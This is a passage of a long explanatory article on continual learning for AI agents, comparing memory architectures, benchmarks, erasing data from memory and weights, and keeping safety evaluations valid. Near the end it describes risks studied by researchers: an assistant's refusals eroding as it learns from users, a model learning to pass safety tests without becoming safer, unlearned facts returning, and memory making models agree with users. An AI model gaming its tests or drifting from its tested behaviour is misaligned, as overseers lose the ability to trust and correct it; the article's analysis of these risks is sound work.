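A block with short chunks adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while one with long chunks changes slowly and keeps things for longer. If a fast block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it and can help restore it, because training links the blocks' starting values. Hope places a fast memory module before this chain. The module is based on Google's earlier Titans design and also learns how to adjust its own updates.

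Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, on 30 and 100 billion tokens, and compared it with a transformer, Titans and several other designs that do without standard attention. Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common-sense reasoning, average at 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
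| SWDE, recalling information from a text in the prompt | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
| FDA, another recall test | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| Finding an item among similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope was best at general language tasks, but the transformer was much better at recalling exact details from its context, which the support agent needs to do with a refund limit. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps standard attention and changes only the feed-forward blocks. It scored 60.8 on the last test, almost the same as the transformer.

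The evidence on continual learning comes mainly from existing Llama 3 models. Behrouz and colleagues gave the models' feed-forward blocks different update speeds and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, the models sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, such as requests to reset a PIN, with new categories arriving over time. The modified models did better than Llama models that relied on examples in the context or models trained with elastic weight consolidation.

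In another experiment, the models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang. When an ordinary model learned both in its context, one after the other, its performance fell to about what it could do without having seen either. Hope with three additional memory levels almost matched the ordinary model's score when it learned each language separately.

The results are promising, but learning two languages in a row is a much smaller test than months of customer service. On general language tasks, removing the chain of blocks lowered Hope's average reasoning score only from 58.1 to 57.3, though that drop is about two thirds of Hope's small lead over Titans. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new. *Position*, which argues for combining a separate long-term memory with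 infrequent updates to the main model, similarly objects that continually training a neural memory just moves the forgetting from the main model to that memory.

A product is also harder to trust if its model keeps changing. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, points out that customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, but one that learns continuously could behave differently for different users.

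A follow-up, *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), describes agents with a medium-term and a long-term memory modeled on Hope's, but these store earlier prompts and responses as text that a person could read. The system found a usable stored response for 47.7% of 310 test prompts. It borrows Hope's different time spans but doesn't train any weights. Google's own "sleep" method from October 2026 does change weights, in an offline phase that the work on Hope deliberately left aside.

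### Engram: a trained memory for each customer

Engram, a company founded in 2025, is trying to turn such methods into a product. Its founders include Sabri Eyuboglu, who led the Cartridges paper, and Jessy Lin, who led the paper on sparse memory fine-tuning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with Lin and chief executive Dan Biderman, Lin explains that Engram trains a model for each team on its documents and its conversations with agents. It uses LoRAs, trained caches and sparse updates, which Biderman says require access to the model's weights. Access is easiest with open models, though the developer of a closed model could agree to provide it.

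The founders' main claim is that such a model can save a lot of tokens, because it has already learned facts such as who handles refund complaints, while an ordinary agent rereads the same files for every question. In its launch announcement, carried by Venture Capital Access Online as *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026), the company says its models match or outperform the leading ones with up to 100 times fewer tokens. Simon Last of Notion, a partner that is testing the models, says they approach the quality of the leading ones with about ten times fewer tokens. The announcement doesn't name a test or a baseline for either figure.

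Some of the founders' numbers are clearly too high. Biderman told Sequoia, which has invested in Engram, that the KV cache for one Wikipedia article takes about 80 GB. Llama 3 70B's cache uses 0.33 MB per token, so 80 GB would hold about 244,000 tokens, or some 180,000 words, the length of a very long novel.

Lin's better argument for training, which doesn't depend on cost, is that an agent can retrieve only what it thinks to search for. If an employee starts a project that resembles one in another department, a trained model might make the connection without being asked. Biderman adds that agents often don't know where to look. Neither gives measurements of how often a trained model makes such connections.

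Both founders expect to keep using retrieval. Biderman says that nobody has worked out which information belongs in the weights, and that constantly changing facts are hard to train in. He would write down last year's hotel room number but memorize the password to his home. By that standard, Engram might train the support agent on how the wholesaler handles complaints and leave the $500 limit in a file.

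In August 2026, Harvey published a test that could help check claims like Engram's. Pereyra and Grupen (2026), in *LAB*, describe an invented law firm with 266 client matters, 9,288 files and 108 million tokens of text. Agents complete 250 tasks, and a language model grades their work against each task's criteria. Engram helped build the test, so it isn't independent, but Harvey has released it for others to use. According to AI Engineer's *Engram*, Engram's research with Harvey combines knowledge in the weights with structured notes and document search, so even this demonstration of trained memory includes readable text.

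Engram's first product is an agent service for large shared workspaces, and its work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in late August. Harvey takes the opposite approach in its own product for now, telling users that they can see and change everything it remembers and that it never uses this memory to train models.

### Changing the base model

Agents' base models change every few months, and a note that says "the hotel's limit is $500" works with any of them. Trained memories are much less portable:

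| Memory | Can the operator detach it? | Can it move to a new base model? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | Yes | Not directly; it needs new training | No |
| Cartridge | Yes | Not directly; it needs new training | No |
| Sparse memory slots | Not the layer itself, but saved slot values can be put back | Not directly; the new model also needs a memory layer | No, though lookups show roughly which slots a fact uses |
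| Hope's blocks | No, they are part of the model; an operator could only restore a saved copy | Not directly | No |

A LoRA corrects the output of one particular matrix, and a new model will have different weights there and perhaps a matrix of a different size. A Cartridge's keys work only if they match the model's queries, and another model will produce different queries.

When the operator changes models, it can retrain the memory from the original documents if it has kept them. The readable text then remains the master copy, and the trained part is a faster way to use it. The total training time depends on how many customers have their own memory. At half an hour each, a thousand Cartridges would take one server with eight H100s about three weeks, and the operator would have to repeat this for every new model.

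## Continual Learning Bench and other tests that compare the architectures

Most of these methods were tested against baselines that their own developers chose, so the results don't show which architecture is better. A fair comparison keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only the memory. The tasks must also be ones that an agent can get better at with experience. Snorkel AI, a company that helps build such tests, points out that solving one math competition problem hardly helps with the next.

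Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, published six series of tasks in June, each with something for the agent to discover:

| Series | Length | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database names and stores things |
| Software bugs | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
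| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Patient survival | 20 datasets from five studies of an invented disease | Which traits affect survival |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects across three stores |

### A database that changes halfway

In the database series, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews in ten tables. Nobody tells it how the database works, and the column names are deliberately obscure. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 queries before it answers each question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

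1 − (queries used / 15).

Suppose an agent is asked how many electronics purchases are verified. Without memory, it might need three queries to find the right table and column and count the entries, and it scores 0.80. If it remembers the table and column from an earlier question, it needs only one query and scores 0.93.

After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column remains with the old prices. A new table replaces the one with the attributes of musical instruments, but the old table remains under another name with some rows missing. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can get a plausible price from the old column without an error message. Last year's note about the hotel can mislead the support agent in the same way.

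### Normalized gain

A strong model can score well on these tasks without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system both with its memory and with a reset after every task. They then calculate a normalized gain:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If an agent scores 0.55 with memory and 0.40 without, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. On the database series, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 0.55 with memory, the best result in the paper. It scored only 0.21 without memory, so its gain was 44%.

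Asawa and colleagues express the gain on each task as a share of the possible improvement, so they can average it over tasks as different as poker and sales forecasts.

### Full context against notes and retrieval

The simplest system in the comparison keeps the entire conversation in the context window. With the notepad, the model instead updates a set of notes at every turn and sees them at the next. Mem0, the store of extracted facts that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also tested, supplies the ten most relevant facts at each step. ACE updates a written playbook after each task. Claude Code runs each series as one long conversation with automatic compaction.

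Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page has the current leaderboard, whose figures differ from the paper's. These are the gains for nine of the twelve systems, in percent:

| Memory | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of all six series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
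| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 8.1 | $13 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 3.6 | $15 |

The leaderboard's costs and detailed radio monitoring results match the paper's, so Snorkel AI seems to have revised the scoring or some of the series without rerunning everything. The largest change is in the gain for the notepad with GPT-5.4, which doubled.

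Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context beats systems built to manage memory, but this does not hold for every model and system. The results that support it include Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest gain of all with full context, and ACE, which cost more than any other system and gained little. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full context at the same cost in the paper and leads it on the leaderboard. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than full context. The margins of error are wide, at ±5.9 points for Mem0 and ±9.1 for full context with GPT-5.4.

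The averages hide large differences between the series. From the paper's detailed scores, one can calculate the gain on each series for the four kinds of memory with GPT-5.4, again in percent:

| Series | Full context | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 24 | 36 | 19 | 7 |
| Software bugs | 7 | 27 | 6 | 18 |
| Radio monitoring | 38 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Patient survival | −2 | −3 | −48 | 13 |
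| Poker | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Furniture sales | 57 | 42 | 53 | 13 |

Mem0 did best on database questions and software bugs, where an agent can reuse separate facts such as the name of a table or the command that runs the tests. Full context did best on radio monitoring and sales, where the agent has to combine many observations. In the radio series, the agent must track 13 channels, some of which are silent for long periods. Mem0 supplied only ten facts at a time, which may be why it fell behind. Full context's lead on radio monitoring is far larger than the variation between runs, but Mem0's lead on software bugs could be chance.

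The notepad's low average with GPT-5.4 is almost entirely due to the patient survival series. Without it, the notepad's average gain would be 19%, compared with 24% for full context and 25% for Mem0.

The benchmark's gains are less certain than they look because Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory but only once without it. In poker, GPT-5.4 without memory won between 81 and 142 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets), depending on which of these four systems it ran in, although the cards were the same. Some of the measured gain or loss is therefore noise in the baseline.

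Second, the full-context agents could also keep information outside their context. In the sales series, the agent's working folder carries over from one year to the next, so the agent can save data, code and even a fitted forecasting model. This series accounts for almost half of Sonnet 4.6's total gain with full context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that if a system keeps its conversation, the state of its tools and an external memory together, a gain over the reset version doesn't show which of them helped.

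### How memory went wrong

Asawa and colleagues give an example from the sales series in which an agent overreacted to its latest result. After deciding it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, the agent forecast almost constant sales of about 228 a year for five years. When its overall score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided it had predicted too few, and its next forecast rose from 321 to 580. The underlying growth rate had not changed, and the agent had years of sales data to estimate it from.

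In the patient survival series, an agent had useful information but didn't apply it. One dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen these variables in earlier studies, but it decided that the groups belonged to a different study and gave all 28 the same survival rates. It earned 0.005 out of a possible 0.162.

Notes can also hurt performance. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds at poker without memory and 340 with full context, but only 115 with the notepad. The opponent's strategy changes four times during the series, so a rule written for one strategy probably lost the agent money against the next.

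Asawa and colleagues split each gain into two parts to see how well systems cope with such changes. One is the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to draw on. The other is the gain on later tasks, when it has also had feedback on the new situation. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 carried the most over from one phase to the next but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and full context with Sonnet 4.6 adapted quickly within a phase. GPT-5.4 with full context carried over almost nothing, even though it had a complete record of the earlier phases.

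### Anthropic's scores on the database series

In Anthropic's November test, which used the same database series, memory raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838. The Chinese news site IT之家 also reports that memory raised Sonnet 5.5's score from 0.644 to 0.833. If the maximum score is 1, both models have a normalized gain of 53%, more than any system in the June paper achieved on this series.

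However, the baseline in this test had no memory, so the result shows only that notes are better than nothing. An agent that kept the earlier questions and queries in its context window might have done as well or better. Running the same models with full context would show whether it does.

If Anthropic scored the answers as Asawa and colleagues did, Opus 5.5 scored higher without memory than every system in the June paper did with it. According to Snorkel AI, a stronger model should not score higher on a good continual learning task unless it also learns differently. The newer models apparently need fewer queries to find their way around an unfamiliar database, so they need memory less. Memory added 0.18 to the score of Opus 5.5 and 0.35 to that of Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The normalized gain does not show this difference because Opus 5.5 also had less room to improve.

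### Contradictory facts and reusable work

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) describe another comparison, MemoryAgentBench, in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They give an agent between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens of text, one piece at a time, then test whether it can find a detail, learn a task from examples, understand a long text as a whole and replace outdated facts. The systems they test include long context windows, several kinds of retrieval, and agents that search repeatedly.

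The test of outdated facts is closest to the support agent's problem. Hu and colleagues pair a true statement with a later one that contradicts it, and instruct the agent to go by the later one. Some questions require a single fact, such as the country where a tool originated. Others, such as where a person's spouse died, require the current version of several facts. The wholesaler's case is harder, because a customer's remark on Friday should not replace the limit that the account manager set on Monday.

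No system did well on all four abilities, which fits the uneven results on Continual Learning Bench. Hu and colleagues focused on text and databases. They describe memory in a model's weights as largely academic and usually less capable than the memory systems in commercial products.

AgentCL, another test from 2026, examines whether an agent reuses earlier work. In some of its series, later tasks are designed to build on solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while in others earlier work may or may not help. If a memory system helps equally in both, its benefit probably doesn't come from reusing particular solutions. AgentCL also tests only memory outside the weights.

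### Prompts against weight updates

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper from July, compares text with changes to the weights. The researchers ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and gave every method the same computing budget within a test:

| Family | Methods | What the model takes into the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | GEPA, ACE | A rewritten instruction or a playbook |
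| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | Changed weights |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | Changed weights |
| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A trained cache for Cartridges; nothing for In-place TTT, which resets after each input |

In the first test, the model learned three unrelated tasks in a row: using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best version, improved the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this improvement was gone after the biology stage. Something much like catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen when only the instructions change and the weights stay the same. An operator could avoid this by keeping separate instructions for each task.

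SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. It trains the model on new examples while pulling its answers toward those of its previous version. This protects old skills, but it is a disadvantage when a fact changes. If the hotel's limit rises from $200 to $500, the previous version's answer is still $200, so SDFT pulls the new version back toward that figure.

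The second test shows this problem. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on facts that had stayed the same. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. SDFT did poorly on the new facts, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA did best on the new facts, scoring up to 0.24, because it wrote them into the prompt. Its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

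GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did best among the methods that change the weights. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward, *rᵢ*, with the rest of the group. In the standard form, the value that training assigns to an answer is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

GRPO raised the score on changed facts by an average of 0.016 without lowering the score on unchanged ones. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adapts most effectively to changes in knowledge, but the improvement is very small, and GEPA scored higher on the new facts themselves.

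The test may also understate how well training works. It presented each fact to the weight-changing methods as a question and answer, without the varied examples that helped in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), apparently an earlier version of their paper, models trained on bare statements were 27.4 points better at reciting a fact than at using it. Training on varied restatements reduced this gap to 5.4 points.

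The third test asked the model to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The researchers trained it on one year after another, from 2015 to 2020. GRPO did badly because the reward was mostly noise. Suppose the model answers "up" four times and "down" four times, and the price rises. The four "up" answers each get a value of +1 and the others −1, so training reinforces whatever reasoning led to "up", even if the price rose by luck. SDFT was steadier and reached about 62% on later years, compared with about 50% before training. Few later years were left to test on by that point, so the 62% figure is based on little data. Like GRPO, the two prompt methods did poorly on later years. GEPA filled its instructions with general advice about financial analysis.

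None of the eight methods retrieves information from an external store. The study therefore shows that a single rewritten prompt accumulates knowledge poorly, but it doesn't test the external memory that an operator would normally use for a refund limit.

A last experiment is closer to an agent's work. It tested agents on chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0%, but that model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts. The models and the sources of experience both differed, so these figures don't show whether text or training works better. Neither method was reliable on long tasks, and the fine-tuned model succeeded 6.7% of the time on ten-step chains.

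Reinforcement learning can also build up skills over several stages if the reward is dependable. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes a 4-billion-weight model that was trained with GRPO on math, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model's average over ten tests rose from 61.6 to 69.9. Its score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 32.7 to 44.7 after the math stage and then to 57.3 during the later stages, which included no math training. Training that changes the weights therefore doesn't always cause forgetting, at least when the skills are related and a program can check the answers.

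### Continual-ARC: returning puzzles and new ones

*Continual-ARC* (November 2026) is a benchmark that allows systems to learn through prompts, external memory or weight updates. The paper reports that a screening of roughly two hundred benchmarks and methods found no comparison of external memory with weight updates on recurring tasks.

The agent receives a stream of small grid puzzles. Each kind of puzzle disappears for a while and then returns with a new grid, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, describes the scoring. The agent loses one point for each wrong answer, one for each demonstration, and all sixteen for an unsolved puzzle. An agent that solves a puzzle after two demonstrations and one wrong answer loses three points. If it has kept the rule, it should lose fewer when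 that kind of puzzle returns.

The blog post reports that built-in memory barely reduced costs for three agent frameworks. One of them, hermes-agent, loaded its notes almost every time a puzzle returned, but they usually contained only general advice. It solved 52% of the 46 returning puzzles for which it received puzzle-specific notes, compared with 81% of the other 129. The notes may not have done harm, because the agent may have written them mainly about difficult puzzles. When the researchers told the frameworks to store one working program for each kind of puzzle, the frameworks saved 17% to 62% of the cost that learning could avoid. Text memory can therefore work well for returning tasks, but its success depends heavily on what the agent writes down.

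*Continual-ARC* cites two other results on notes for similar puzzles. In one study, a memory that the model kept rewriting improved its performance at first and then hurt it. In the other, a system that kept notes on each game practically solved the public games of ARC-AGI-3, but nobody has tested it on other games.

Weight updates had a different benefit, helping a model solve puzzles it had never seen. Lorica reports that the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with guidance from a stronger one. With two users sharing one learner, its success rate on the new puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%. This is good evidence that training can produce a more general skill, because notes about old puzzles would not necessarily help with new ones.

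Lorica attributes "some" of the 44-point rise to learning to use the agent framework but doesn't say how much, so the full rise is an upper limit on how much better the model became at solving puzzles. An operator would probably see a smaller gain from giving a leading model the same training, because such a model already knows how to call tools and submit answers. A control model trained only to use the framework would show how much of the improvement was specific to the puzzles.

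### Which tasks suit which architecture

An external store is the best choice for separate facts that change, such as the hotel's refund limit. The agent needs only one or two of these facts at a time and can find them by the customer's name. In Continual Learning Bench's database series, which is similar, Mem0 did better than full context with the same model. Training is a poor fit because each new limit has to override one the model has already learned.

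If the operator can afford it, a long context is better when the agent has to combine many observations from one stretch of work. If the hotel disputes six deliveries, the agent may find the reason only by comparing the orders, the courier's records and the earlier messages. Notes made before that comparison may have left out the detail that matters.

Weight updates look most promising for skills that the agent should apply to cases it hasn't seen. The wholesaler might train an agent on thousands of complaints so that it learns to inspect an order before paying a refund. This training requires a reliable sign of success. The customer accepting a refund is a poor sign, because customers also accept refunds they shouldn't have received.

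Where these conclusions involve training, they rest on small models. Continual Learning Bench has not yet tested any system that updates its weights. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes plans to add such systems, along with open models and longer tasks. The benchmark's longest series is now 120 poker hands, while a support agent might handle that many messages in a day and work for the same customers for years. *Continual-ARC* describes a method that turns an agent's reflections into an adapter, but tests it only on tasks that recurred at most three times.

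The leaderboard is also out of date for the methods it covers. It has no results for Opus 5.5, whose better notes could change the ranking, or for GPT-6 Astra, whose better use of long contexts should raise the full-context method's score.

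## What operators can read, correct, delete and undo under each architecture

The benchmarks compare agents' success rates and costs, but none measures whether an operator can find a wrong refund limit in an agent's memory, replace it and be sure the old one is gone. The table compares what an operator can read, correct, delete and undo in six kinds of memory. The trained cache is a Cartridge made from the wholesaler's contracts, and the customer adapter is a LoRA trained on the same contracts. The shared weights belong to a model like Composer, which one developer updates for all its customers.

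| Memory | Read | Correct | Delete | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files | Yes, in any editor | Edit the line | Delete the file, its old versions and all copies | Restore an old version, if the system kept one |
| Vector store | Yes, if the text is stored with the vectors | Replace the chunk and embed it again | Delete the chunk and its vector | Only from a backup or the original documents |
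| Long context | Yes, except for encrypted summaries | Edit the history and pay to process it again | Cut the passage and every later message that repeats it | Reload a saved transcript |
| Trained cache | No | Retrain from corrected documents | Discard the cache, or retrain it without the document | Load a saved copy |
| Customer adapter | No | Retrain from corrected documents | Discard the adapter, or retrain it without the document | Load a saved copy |
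| Shared weights | No | Only the developer can, by further training | No reliable method short of retraining | Only the developer can, by restoring an old version |

Memory that nobody can read may still be easy to undo. An operator that keeps a copy of last week's adapter can return to exactly that state, while a folder of notes without saved versions may be impossible to restore. Operators can undo changes to text more precisely, because they can restore one line of a note and keep everything else the agent has learned since. Loading last week's adapter removes the mistake but also discards a week of useful training.

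A correction to the store is useful only if it also changes what the agent does. In the study of changed facts that Bronsdon cites, a store in which the latest entry takes precedence scored no higher than an append-only one, and both scored lower than having no memory. After changing the hotel's limit, the wholesaler should therefore start a new session and ask the agent what the limit is.

### Erasing one hotel's contract

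Suppose the hotel's owner closes her account and demands that the wholesaler erase her contract, which contains her name, home address and bank details as well as the $500 limit. The agent has used the contract for six months.

If the memory consists of text files, an employee can search for the owner's name and account number and delete the matching files and their old versions. Information copied into other files is harder to remove. A summary of the spring's disputes may mention the hotel, and a wiki page on refunds may use its contract as an example. A text search finds these if they repeat a name or number, but it will miss a sentence such as "one seaside customer got a higher limit after the flood", which still identifies the hotel to anyone who knows the area. The wholesaler can require the agent to list the sources of every page it writes, so that it can later find the pages that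 drew on the contract and have a model rewrite them from the remaining sources. It also has to clear the session logs, or a later dreaming job could put the terms back into memory.

In a vector store, the system can use the contract's document number to find every chunk that came from it. It has to delete the vectors as well as the text, because text can often be reconstructed from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Summaries that mention the contract are separate documents with their own numbers, so they need the same search as the wiki pages.

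With a long context, the operator deletes the contract from the saved history, along with any later message in which the agent quoted it. If the provider has already compacted the history into an encrypted item, the operator can't check whether that item contains the contract. The safe course is to discard the item and compact the edited transcript again.

If the hotel has its own Cartridge, the operator can delete it. If one Cartridge covers all the contracts, the operator has to retrain it without the hotel's contract. The wholesaler must also delete the practice conversations that the model generated about the contract, because they restate its terms.

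Retraining works for an adapter too, provided that the wholesaler has kept a log of the training data. Researchers call the result exact unlearning. If A is the training procedure, D the log and *x* the contract with everything derived from it, the new adapter should be one that

A(D ∖ {*x*})

could have produced, where D ∖ {*x*} is the log without the contract. An adapter trained this way has never received the contract, so nobody needs to test whether it has forgotten it.

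The hard part is finding everything derived from the contract. Suppose the wholesaler trained the adapter on its contracts in January and on the agent's conversations in March. In between, the agent may have based an offer to another customer on the hotel's terms. Removing the contract from the January data would leave that offer in the March data. The wholesaler can search the later conversations for names and figures, but no search will find text that the contract influenced without leaving a recognizable phrase.

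The wholesaler can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data in advance. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing the training data into shards, training one model on each and combining the models' answers. Deleting an item then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. If the wholesaler had twenty adapters, each covering a twentieth of the customers, it would have to retrain only one. Each adapter learns from less data, however, which can make it less accurate.

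If a developer trained its shared weights on the contract, the wholesaler can only ask the developer to act. The developer could return to a version from before the contract arrived, but at one update every five hours, going back six months would discard about 870 updates, all of which also drew on other customers' sessions. If the agent saw the contract only once or twice, the model probably retains very little of it, though the developer would struggle to prove this. The model may retain much more of a text that appeared in hundreds of sessions.

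### How well unlearning removes facts from weights

Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by changing the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. A common approach minimizes

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ).

L_forget is the model's loss on the text it should forget, and L_retain is its loss on other text it should still handle well. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the contract. The second term protects the model's other abilities, and λ sets how strongly.

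After this training, the model may no longer answer questions about the contract, but that is weak evidence that the information is gone. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget when the unlearning method also protected their other abilities. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, as companies routinely do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

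This happens because unlearning with a strong second term moves each weight only slightly. If rounded values are 0.02 apart, a weight that moved by 0.001 has about a 5% chance of rounding to a different value. Most weights therefore round to the values they would have had without the unlearning, and much of the deleted knowledge returns even if nobody attacks the model.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to reverse unlearning and found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods. This is consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a model kept traces of facts it had forgotten by accident.

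*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that held up better. It applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a partly randomized copy of the model to imitate the result. The copy learns the behavior without the hidden traces. In small language and arithmetic tests, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the data, and needed 60% to 80% as much computing. That would help a developer that otherwise had to retrain from the start, but it is far too much computing to remove one contract.

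Most of this research is about removing whole books or a dangerous field of knowledge, so it may not predict exactly what happens to a single contract. How much a remaining trace matters also depends on who has the weights. Anyone can round the weights of an open model or fine-tune it, but a customer who can only send messages to the agent can do neither. For the wholesaler, unlearning may be enough to stop an agent from quoting the $500, but it doesn't justify telling the owner that her contract is gone.

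### Why safety tests expire when weights change

Weight updates also cause a more general problem than deleting one known item, because any tests of the agent were run on earlier weights. Fazl Barez describes this problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026). A government institute's report on a model's risks is useful only while users still get the model that the institute tested. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk for researchers in the field, raises the same concern about alignment methods, many of which also assume a single fixed model.

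Barez describes how an agent could become less safe without anyone attacking it. A coding assistant refuses a request that looks like hacking, and the user replies that she is a security professional. Such claims are usually true, so the assistant earns a higher reward when it gives in. After thousands of these exchanges, it refuses less often, even when the user is lying. The support agent could change in the same way. If most customers who protest a refused refund are right, the agent will learn from training to pay whenever someone protests.

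The weights that make a model refuse harmful requests are also used for its other abilities, and nothing prevents an update from changing them. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore affect safety training as well as other skills. Repeating safety tests after every update helps, but Barez points out that if the model also learns from being tested, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

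Readable memory doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) study agents whose harmless memories from earlier tasks gradually affect their behavior on later, unrelated ones. Most safety tests miss this because they examine one task at a time. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe models bringing remembered details into conversations where they don't belong. For example, a note about the hotel's late payment in March might turn up in a message about a broken delivery. *PersistBench* also describes how memories about a user make models more likely to agree with that user.

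Text memory does make these effects easier to isolate. The wholesaler can run the same test on the agent with and without its notes. If the agent behaves badly only with the notes, the wholesaler can remove half of them, test again, and repeat until it finds the one responsible. Emptying the store returns the agent to the system the developer tested. There is no comparable way to remove one session from Composer's weights.

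Barez lists four possible remedies and says that none is fully developed:

| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limits on drift | New tests once the model has moved a set distance from the tested version |
| Update logs | Detailed records of what the model learned in use |
| Separate stable parts | Fixed components for safety behavior, with learning confined to other components |
| Continuous certification | Ongoing monitoring, with regulators able to follow the model's behavior |

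A limit on drift needs a measure of distance. One option is to give the tested model and the current one the same prompts and calculate the average divergence between their answers:

average over prompts *x* of D_KL( p_tested(· | *x*) ‖ p_current(· | *x*) ) ≤ ε.

When the average exceeds ε, the developer has to test the model again. However, an average can hide a rare but serious change. If the agent behaves as before on 9,990 prompts out of 10,000 and gives away bank details on the other ten, the average will hardly change. To catch this, the set of prompts would have to include many dangerous requests, with a separate limit for those.

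Logs help only if companies keep them, so a regulator would have to prohibit settings like the one in OpenClaw-RL that deletes the log at every update. Even a complete log would show only what data went into the training, not what the model learned from it.

An adapter is easy to keep separate from the main model, whose weights stay frozen. But it can still change how the main model behaves. For example, an adapter trained on refund disputes can weaken a refusal that the main model learned earlier, so the developer would have to test the two together.

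A test suite that takes a day to run can't continuously certify a model that changes almost five times a day. The developer would have to release updates less often or rely on quicker, shallower tests between full runs. In January, Barez thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. Two months later, Cursor described its five-hour update cycle, though for a specialized coding model.

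### Testing where an agent is heading

Retesting after every update becomes impractical when each customer's agent learns something different. A thousand agents that each update once a day would need a thousand rounds of tests daily. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing how an agent changes over time instead of testing one version of it.

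They describe the agent after turn *t* of session *s* by its internal state, *z*, which includes its notes, conversation and weights. Its answer to an input *x* comes from the distribution

p(· | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*),

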